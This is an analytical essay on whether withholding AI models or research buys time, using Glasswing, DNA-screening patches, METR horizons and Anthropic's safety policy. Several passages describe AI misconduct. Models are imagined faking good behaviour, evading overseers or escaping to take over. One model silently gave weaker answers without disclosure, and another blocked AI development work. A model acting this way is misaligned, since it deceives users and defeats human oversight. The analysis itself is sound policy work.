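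The evidence on discovery is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a small test on the blog I've done some things, gave other models the relevant file for each of nine flaws that Mythos had found, without saying what was wrong. GPT-5.5 and a few others found four of the nine. Most models had only a single run, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that Mythos is not the only model that could find these flaws.

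So restricting Mythos Preview probably delayed exploiting flaws more than finding them. Delaying exploitation is reasonable, since an attacker needs to do both. But the restriction also disadvantaged defenders outside the programme, who could search for flaws with public models but lacked the model that would have saved them the most triage. Epoch AI notes that a model that can build a working exploit can also check that a suspected flaw is real, so its reports contain fewer false alarms and reviewers waste less time.

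### How much maintainers fixed

Two very different accounts of Glasswing's results circulated in November 2026, both drawn from Anthropic's records. The company publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported, or plans to report, to open-source projects.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 37,966 | Candidates from Anthropic's models, before anyone checked them |
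| 6,009 | Candidates that outside security firms confirmed as real, of 6,376 they reviewed |
| 5,087 | Findings reported to maintainers, 3,225 of them directly by Anthropic, possibly with false positives |
| 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch |
| 217 | Ledger entries marked fixed |
| 4,866 | Ledger entries reported to maintainers and not marked fixed |
| 442 | Public records of flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic |

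The first four figures are from the dashboard, Anthropic (2026), as it stood on 2 November. The next two are from a count of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. Poireault (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Garrity started with the ledger's 7,349 entries and removed 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. That left 5,276 flaws, of which 217 (about 4%) were marked fixed, 4,866 had been sent to maintainers and 193 had not yet been sent.

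Anthropic's figure of 629 is the better measure of patches. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found that the 217 are a subset of the 629. Anthropic's disclosure rules probably explain most of the difference. The company normally keeps the details of a flaw private for around 45 days after a patch comes out, to give users time to install it, so the ledger may not yet list a recently patched flaw as fixed. Even so, 629 is only 12% of the reports, and a patch protects only the users who have installed it.

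Neither number includes the repairs that Glasswing's partners made to their own products, which may well be the larger part of the programme's effect. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws by late May, but there is no public count of how many they have since fixed.

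VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) draws two further conclusions that the data do not support. Garrity treats the jump in duplicates since September, from two to well over a thousand, as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. That would be valuable evidence about the rediscovery rate, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump mostly reflects the company tidying its records. Garrity also doubts that the danger was ever so great, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws. But attackers would also leave these flaws alone if maintainers had repaired them in time, which was the programme's purpose.

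The criticism that Glasswing overloaded maintainers is much stronger. Anthropic said in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. By October it had over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, had manually reviewed about 6,000, and said that human checking was still the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced a free scanner for projects. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. Sending unchecked reports avoids the shortage of reviewers, but it leaves the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time.

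Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 of Anthropic's reports. Of the first 34, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine still to assess. Outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but a maintainer can infer little from that rate about unreviewed findings. The rate also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer will never bother to fix. Cornelißen notes that since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of the volume of reports from all sources. Its maintainers therefore no longer have a period of secrecy in which to fix those flaws.

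Comparing the dashboard with an earlier version shows that patches grew far more slowly than reports or candidates. On 22 May it listed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, according to a mailing-list post archived by Openwall (2026), and Anthropic then had 23,019 candidates. Over the next five and a half months, candidates rose by about 2,800 a month, reports by about 650 and patches by about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the flaws already reported to them. The backlog of dangerous flaws is smaller, because some reports are false alarms, many flaws are minor, and many reports are only weeks old. But at this pace, a five-month delay gives maintainers time for about 500 patches, however many flaws the model finds.

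Organisations that repair their own code move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this speed to companies fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. Large open-source projects can also be quick. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Having the authority and staff to change the code seems to have mattered more than which model found the flaw.

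### Reaching hospitals and utilities

Even a timely patch has to reach the organisations that attackers are likely to hit. Ee and Kraprayoon argued this in June, when about three months of the head start remained. They support managed access, but they think society will waste the time unless somebody does three further jobs.

One task is deciding which defenders to help first. Energy, water, transport and communications would come first, along with software that many sectors share. Another task is turning a capable model into a tool that a water company can use, which means testing it on a replica of the control system before using it on the real one. The last is distributing the tool, which includes sending engineers to work inside organisations that could not hire their own.

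Glasswing's partners are among the best-defended organisations in the world. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities often have old systems and little money for security, and they can't match the salaries banks pay. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that these organisations were protected partly because skilled human attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap AI removes that protection. Security companies have little reason to build products for small customers with unusual needs, so Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for the work or promise to buy the results. Their example is an American programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch security flaws in hospitals.

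They cite China's experience with Covid-19 as an example of what happens when nobody does this work. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but the country's vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones, and too few vulnerable older people took them. When the controls ended, a devastating wave of deaths followed.

Ee and Kraprayoon describe the problem convincingly, but much of what they propose would take longer than the delay that was available. They assumed that open-weight models trailed by about eight months, but in this case the lag was about five. A government cannot set up a replica power grid, test tools on it and train a corps of engineers in that time, though it might if it had started before the model existed. Five months is enough to follow their suggestion of starting with companies that already serve thousands of customers, such as cloud providers and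 firms that run security for others. An improvement at one of these companies protects many small organisations that do nothing themselves.

A hospital's most urgent need is also probably not an AI tool. AISI found in tests that Mythos Preview could break into systems with weak security, and advised applying updates regularly, controlling access properly, configuring systems securely and keeping good logs. A finder that wants to protect hospitals within five months would probably do better to pay for this routine work than to hand out access to its model.

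### The attacks of autumn 2026

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that by late September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, with no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still saw no increase in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

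The timing suggests that the head start ended when a model like GLM-5.3 became public and the attacks began, and some of the evidence fits. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as attributing the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers supply access to closed models, so some attackers may not have needed a public one.

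But the NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and that the tools let them do nothing a typical attacker couldn't do without them. The frameworks, which programmers built for authorised testing, spread in the same months and could have caused much of the rise on their own. Victims may also have become better at recognising AI in an attack. To separate these explanations, investigators would need to know which models the attackers used and whether the same attacks would have worked with the models of six months earlier.

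The reports show a mismatch between the defence and the attacks. Glasswing looked for previously unknown flaws, but the attackers used old weaknesses that organisations had failed to fix. An extra thousand patches for unknown flaws would have stopped few of them. Glasswing still helped, because attackers in the autumn could not use flaws that defenders had removed in the summer. But the mismatch suggests that organisations outside the programme needed the five months at least as much as those inside it, and for different work.

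### When the fix came first

Researchers at Microsoft handled another dangerous finding in the opposite order, repairing the defence before they announced the weakness. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check customers' orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023 the researchers began testing whether AI protein-design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that the software would miss them. The design tools were already public, so the researchers had no model to withhold. They kept back their result and the details of their method while they worked privately with the makers of the screening software and with biosecurity specialists.

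Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues described the process and general results in a preprint in December 2024. Their full paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, came out in *Science* on 2 October 2025. By then the software makers had deployed patches.

The study covered four screening tools and more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern. Before the patches, the tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences, and some performed much worse than others. Afterwards they caught on average about 97% of the versions that computer predictions rated most likely to keep their harmful function. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have worked. Better tools also don't help when a company does not screen its orders.

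The paper explains the weakness and the repair, but the data and code that would most help someone repeat the method are not freely available. The researchers deposited them with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation that checks who is asking for access and why, and sets stricter conditions for the more hazardous material. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of the usual open data, so other scientists can still check the work once their requests have been reviewed.

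The DNA case went better than Glasswing mainly because it was a much smaller job. The researchers needed only a few software makers to act, and each could protect many DNA companies with one update. Glasswing had reported flaws to 680 open-source projects by November, and a great many users then had to install the fixes. The Microsoft team could also test each patch against a fixed set of sequences and see how much of the gap remained, whereas a model that searches all the world's software keeps finding more flaws.

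The weakness stayed private for about a year before the preprint and nearly two years before the full paper. Anyone with the same public design tools could have found it in that time. The researchers were counting on few people looking, which is safer for an obscure question in biology than for flaws in a browser that thousands of people attack every day.

### Questions that predict whether defenders will use the time

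A finder can ask most of the following questions before deciding to withhold anything. The answers are more useful than a general belief that defenders will make some use of a head start.

1. **How many separate organisations have to act?** A few software makers can agree on a patch in private. Hundreds of volunteer projects cannot, and thousands of hospitals will act at very different speeds. Replacing the world's encryption involves so many that it takes years.
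2. **Can the people who get access make the repair themselves?** Mozilla could change Firefox on its own authority. A company that finds a flaw in somebody else's library has to wait for the maintainer.
3. **What is the slowest step, and how much can it finish in the pessimistic case?** At Glasswing's rate of about 100 open-source patches a month, a five-week delay is worth about 115 patches. If the finder needs 2,000, it should pay for more maintainers before it pays for more searching.
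4. **Who will pay for the rest of the chain, and have they agreed to?** Credits for a model do not pay for a hospital's night-time maintenance. An agreement reached after the delay has started uses up part of it.
5. **Will the fix install itself?** Browsers update automatically, but the equipment that runs a water plant usually does not. If users have to act, the finder should count the fix as finished when they have installed it.
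6. **Does the defence match the likely attack?** If criminals are getting in with stolen passwords, a search for unknown flaws will help their next victim very little.
7. **Can anyone outside see whether the work is getting done?** The public can follow Glasswing's open-source repairs month by month, but not most of its partners' own. A finder that publishes only how many flaws it has found gives outsiders no way to tell whether an extra month of silence is helping.

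## Using the time for safety research and regulation

A patch keeps its value after a delay ends because the flaw stays fixed. Safety research and regulation lack this advantage. A developer can use its lead to make its own systems safe, and governments can use the time to write rules, but frontier AI keeps changing while they work. A method for controlling one model may fail on its successor, and a rule written for this year's systems may not cover next year's.

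Toner's case for delay is based on fixed capabilities becoming cheaper to reach, and she did not extend it to systems that escape human control. Delay at the frontier requires a separate argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made.

### How openness narrows the leader's margin

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) considers what happens if developers freely publish their algorithms and ideas and release their source code as soon as they can. He focuses mainly on the last stage before somebody builds AI far more capable than people, when a developer has to make sure the system does what its designers intend.

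Developers who all have the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close behind the leader. This leaves the leader less time to pause for safety work, some of which may be possible only once the rest of the system exists. In Bostrom's example, that work takes six months. A team with an eight-month lead can do it and still be first, but a team with a two-month lead loses its lead, perhaps to a competitor that skips the work.

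A narrow lead also rules out safety measures that make a system perform worse. If a safe version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with time to spare can use it. The developer might need to accept the slower version only until researchers find a safe design without the slowdown or the leader secures an international agreement against the unsafe one.

Openness also increases the number of competitors who could go ahead without safeguards. If each independently has a 10% chance of being willing to do so, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 19% with two competitors (1 − 0.9²) and 65% with ten.

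Bostrom also considers arguments for sharing research. Sharing makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI to itself, and Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought fears of such hoarding were justified. Outsiders may also improve safety more than capability, because a developer gets plenty of objective feedback about what its system can do but much less about whether the system is safe, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. Openness about capabilities gives governments and the public more warning. If developers expect to share in the benefits whoever wins, they have less reason to cut corners.

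Bostrom is less convinced that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, since developers who share code may all build in the same flaw. He tentatively concludes that openness about science and code makes control harder in the final stage, while openness about safety techniques is good as long as it does not reveal much else. He sees a case for sharing early research and closing later, because other developers would have learned those results by the final stage anyway. But a developer who can close later has not credibly promised to share anything.

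The argument is sound if the laboratory has a long enough lead over its closest competitor. The gap of four to seven months in cyber capability between closed and open-weight models is relevant to misuse by criminals, but a laboratory considering a pause needs to know how far behind the next laboratory is. That lead may be short, since OpenAI and Anthropic announced several of the same mathematical results within hours of each other in autumn 2026. If the nearest rival is one month behind and withholding a method adds three, the leader has four months, which is too short for Bostrom's six months of safety work.

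### What six months is worth at the present pace

The non-profit evaluator METR measures progress by a model's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The evaluators estimate how long an expert takes over each task, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. If *t* is the expert's time and *h* is the horizon, the curve has the form

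*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* sets how steeply success falls off on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon of public models, the length of tasks they can handle, now doubles about every 3.6 months, measured mostly on software tasks. If a leader and its rival are both on that trend, a lead of *m* months makes the leader's horizon 2^(*m*/3.6) times its rival's. A six-month lead is about 1.7 doublings, so the leader's model can handle tasks roughly three times as long. In March 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months, at which the same lead would give a factor of only 1.8.

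For a developer that wants to pause, this is mostly bad news. A leader that stops improving its model stays ahead until its closest rival has made up the difference. If the difference is *g* doublings and the rival's doubling time is *d* months, the leader can stop for

*g* × *d* months.

An advantage of 1.7 doublings allows a pause of six months at the present rate, compared with nearly a year at the older rate. If a safety team spends six months studying a model while its colleagues keep building, its findings will be about a model with about a third of the newest model's horizon.

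The threefold figure does not mean that the leader's model is three times as capable, useful or dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A threefold increase may likewise be a much bigger step at one point on the scale than at another.

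The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in these times, including for tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 10% change in the doubling time would put the value of a six-month lead between 2.9 and 3.6. The trend itself could still be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

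A more serious doubt is whether benchmark tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. On messy work, the horizon may therefore grow by much less than a factor of three in six months.

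The doubling time also doesn't measure how much safety research can be done in six months. If AI helps with safety research as much as it helps with making models more capable, researchers can do more safety work in a month now than they could in 2025, and the faster pace of AI progress does less harm. Safety research has no comparable measure, partly because much of it has no agreed test of success.

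### What laboratories already hold back

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. Bostrom had considered that openness could speed up progress, but thought this mattered less than openness making the race closer. Anthropic also withheld access to the first version of its model Claude while using it for safety research. It trained the model in spring 2022 and offered it to the public in March 2023. The delay didn't hold the field back for long, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

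Google DeepMind's reported restrictions seem to have had a commercial motive. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes a Financial Times report that the laboratory had made it harder to publish research, based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the same report on a six-month embargo for "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. An embargo delays rivals equally whether its purpose is profit or safety, but a company that withholds papers to protect its sales has no particular reason to use the lead to work on safety.

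In November 2026 Anthropic withheld evidence about how fast its own research was going. METR had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, along with figures on computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

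METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the redacted parts include an analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore read that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration, but they can't examine why.

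Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If one laboratory doubles its pace while a rival continues at the old pace, the first gains a month of lead every month. Anything that would let the rival match that pace is worth more to the rival than almost any single method. But the same evidence would help a government decide whether and how soon to act. When the chair of a UK House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company that it could not give the committee the full report. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. White also described the information as highly commercially sensitive, and outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic would have redacted for that reason alone.

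So the silence that is supposed to give lawmakers time can also deprive them of the evidence they need to use it.

### Whether developers spend a lead on safety

OpenAI once used part of a substantial lead to work on safety. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company said it had worked for more than six months after training to make its model GPT-4 safer before releasing it publicly. No competitor had a comparable model on the market at the time, so OpenAI lost relatively little by waiting.

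Holding back a finished model is also much easier than stopping work on the next one. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If METR is right that AI now accounts for most of the speed-up in Anthropic's research, a laboratory that withholds a model from the public but uses it internally may finish the next one sooner. The public would then have more time to prepare for the current model but less for its successor.

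The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment. According to GovAI, its main reason was a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does, and a company that slows down alone falls behind. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. TIME reported that the company still promised to delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the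 risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic kept the appendix when it revised the policy in July.

Critics reply that a safety commitment matters most when it is hardest to keep. *The Voluntary Brake* compares the old policy to a brake that works only while the driver consents, and argues that the company had built its identity on a willingness to stop. In November 2026, more than a thousand people signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. The Next Web covered the statement in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

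Anthropic's reason is Bostrom's argument applied to a developer without much of a lead. It is a good reason not to pause when a rival is two weeks behind, but a poor one when the lead is six months. Under the new policy, the company's own leaders decide which situation they are in, although they can't see their competitors' unreleased models and have a strong incentive to think the race is close. The critics are right that the old promise would have constrained the company more. Their argument is weaker if it assumes that a pause by Anthropic alone would have made the world much safer, because that depends on the size of Anthropic's lead, which nobody outside the company has measured.

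Anthropic's intentions were tested within the year. Its policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought from the published evidence that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the letter written three weeks later, White says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to "pace the frontier" and for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. White also mentions voluntary steps in that direction, but no pause.

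A laboratory's general promise to use the time well is weak evidence for withholding its research. It is more useful to know what share of the lead will go to safety work that could not have happened otherwise. If a company with a six-month lead uses a tenth of it this way, it gains about 18 days of such work.

### How long rules take

Withholding a method slows the rivals who lack it but not the developer who has it. Lawmakers who want rules in place before anyone builds a dangerous new system must finish before the leading developer builds it, and withholding the method does not delay that date unless the developer also slows down. Withholding helps more with rules about how such systems spread, such as tests that a developer must run before it releases a model's weights.

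Recent timetables give some idea of what fits into a delay of three to seven months.

| Step | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| METR assesses Anthropic | August to October 2026 | 2.5 months |
| Six US companies form safety teams and hire outside auditors | 29 September to 31 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Minimum standards for those companies' internal controls | 29 September 2026 to 31 January 2027 | 4 months |
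| California passes SB 53, a law on safety at large AI developers | January to September 2025 | Nearly 9 months |
| Countries agree a global framework, if they meet the UN's target | November 2026 to November 2027 | 12 months |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | April 2021 to August 2024 | 39 months |

The American deadlines come from a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the White House announced the dates on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX then had four weeks to form their teams and hire auditors. The main advantage of voluntary rules is that companies can agree to them faster than a legislature can pass a law, but companies can also withdraw from them.

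If an auditor starts on 1 January and takes as long as METR did, the results would arrive in the second half of March, more than five and a half months after the companies signed. A three-month delay would end before the auditor had started, and a seven-month delay would leave a few weeks to act on the findings.

The UN target is harder to reach. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. At METR's current doubling time, the length of task that public models can handle would grow about tenfold in that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately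 slow down. If they are right, a framework finished on time could still be too late to govern how companies build such systems.

In three months, a government can get companies to appoint people and share test results, and issue orders under its existing powers. In seven months, it can also complete an outside assessment and perhaps pass a bill that lawmakers had already largely drafted. Seven months is too short to write and pass a law from scratch, agree a treaty or set up a new inspectorate. Withholding research for that long can therefore give officials time to finish rules that are nearly ready, but not to develop new ones.

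One way around this is to pass a rule early that takes effect when a developer crosses a stated threshold, but somebody has to notice the crossing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months later, or about one doubling at the current pace. A rule with such a trigger would need assessors inside the company before it reaches the threshold, with the right to tell the government what they find.

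## Counting the costs of waiting

While maintainers write patches and lawmakers finish their rules, everyone else goes without the research. The delay causes losses that add up every month, such as missed benefits and slower work by outside researchers, and one-time losses, such as the expense of setting up secrecy and the loss of people's trust. The gap between what insiders and the public know also grows for as long as the research is withheld.

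### Costs that accrue every month

The main loss from each month of waiting is the work outsiders would have done with the research. In July, two teams solved the same encryption problem within hours of each other, using a model that OpenAI had just released. If OpenAI had withheld the model for another three months, both teams would probably have found their proofs about three months later.

Someone withholding a result can estimate the work lost by multiplying the number of people who would use it by how much more each would get done with it than with the best alternative. Suppose 10,000 researchers would use a withheld model, and each would get 5% more done than with the best public one. Each month of delay then loses 500 researcher-months of work. The loss falls to zero once a rival releases something as good, which is also when the delay stops being useful.

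The finder also loses sales. *Anthropic's Success Sparks Server Crunch* (The Information, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised sales had reached $19 billion by the end of February, so each 1% of sales lost by waiting would have cost the company about $16 million a month. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, quotes Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, as writing that it "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June. Amodei was defending the company's record and gave no figure for the loss. Anthropic probably lost more of its lead in the market than in research, because its own staff had access throughout.

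The best way to reduce what is lost in each month of waiting is to withhold less. A developer can release a model that refuses only the dangerous tasks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Fable 5 passed the requests it blocked to an older model, Opus 4.8, so users lost only the difference between the two models. But even a narrow block can slow research. One of Fable 5's blocks covered work on building advanced AI, and Fortune (2026) reported that researchers complained it would hold back AI development outside Anthropic.

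### Costs paid once

An organization that wants to withhold its research first has to restrict who sees the work, vet its partners and draw up agreements with them. Its security and legal staff can estimate most of these costs. The costs are about the same for one month of secrecy as for six, so a very short delay may not be worth setting up.

Lost trust is harder to measure. One method is to compare departures before and after a new secrecy rule with departures at similar laboratories without one. Google DeepMind is an obvious test case. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, gives figures from Zeki Data, which tracks researchers and engineers at ten firms. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of these workers for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki's researchers note that the decline coincided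 with tighter publication rules, including the six-month embargo on strategic papers.

Secrecy probably explains only part of this. Staff also blamed low morale, large cash offers from rivals and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. The ratio would also have fallen if DeepMind had hired fewer people. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, which said in 2023 that it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost. Researchers may well accept a restriction they knew about when they joined but resent one imposed later. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab.

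Anthropic suffered a similar and unnecessary loss of trust in June, when Fable 5 at first gave some people who were building AI a weaker model's answers without telling them. After complaints, the company made the switch visible within days but kept the restriction. It could have disclosed the switch from the start and lost much less trust.

### The widening gap

At the doubling time METR found, a company that keeps its newest models private for four months has systems that can handle tasks about twice as long as public models can. After eight months, they can handle tasks nearly five times as long. A developer can measure this gap by running the same tests on its best internal model and its best public one. It can measure a gap in information by counting the days between when its staff learn something important and when an independent outsider confirms it.

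This harm grows faster than the length of the delay. If the gap grows steadily, and each month's harm is proportional to the size of the gap, withholding the research for six months does four times as much harm as withholding it for three.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that by November 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models internal for good. The sources are anonymous, but their account fits what the companies have shown. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

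Outsiders can also fall behind on plain facts. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the company was less sure in the private version of the same report, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The difference matters because a doubling is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

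In this case, Anthropic could have avoided almost all of the loss from waiting by publishing the range of estimates and withholding the methods, because a range of estimates reveals very little about how to speed up research.

### The argument against delaying public release

*Beware delaying public deployment* is a June 2026 essay by a member of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Its main concern is the widening gap, and it tentatively recommends that developers not delay a model's public release unless they also slow its development and their own use of it.

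The argument is about models that do AI research. A company uses one model internally to build a more capable successor, then uses the successor to build another. Eventually it releases a model that can take over, either for its own goals or on behalf of a few people. The disaster happens after the release, but its cause is earlier, when the model gets its goals from the AI that builds it. A safety check just before release comes too late, because by then the model may be able to fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it or escape from the company's computers. Competition will also be pushing the company to release it anyway.

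Delaying the release hides this process without stopping it. The public and most of government lose sight of how far AI has come. Power concentrates in the company because nobody else has comparable tools, and outside safety researchers have only weaker models to study. When a release finally comes, publicly available capabilities jump, and society has less time to adjust than it would have had with several smaller releases.

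The American government's response to Mythos Preview gives some idea of how governments handle a jump. According to Lawfare, the administration had allowed unrestricted releases, but some of its members were soon proposing strict licensing. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, wanted developers to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies must. On 2 June an executive order provided for federal screening of some models for up to 30 days. Fable 5 came out a week later. On 12 June Amazon told officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the White House imposed export controls covering all foreign nationals. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (Stimson Center, 2026) recounts that Anthropic found the controls too complicated to apply and pulled both Fable and Mythos.

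But the alarm began while the model was still private. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model, which it did not intend to release. Governments evidently don't need a public release to notice that something has changed. This weakens the claim that withholding access keeps them uninformed, at least when the developer chooses to tell them. The point about power is unaffected, because reading about a model doesn't let anyone use it.

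The essay concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the near term. Over one to five years, the author finds the effect unclear, because wider use also shows people the dangers and lets more defenders prepare. In the long term, the author thinks delay is probably harmful. The essay also concedes that keeping the public permanently behind the defenders might be the best strategy against misuse, but this would be expensive and need great discipline, and a single lapse would produce the jump the author fears.

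The author also concedes that release speeds up rivals' research, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback. Competitors can use a public model to automate their own work or train on its outputs. Blocks like the one in Fable 5 would reduce this effect, but they would also annoy the researchers who complained about that one. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this drawback.

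The author tentatively believes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. This is the wrong standard for that decision, because a wave of attacks on hospitals could justify a few months' wait despite falling far short of a global catastrophe.

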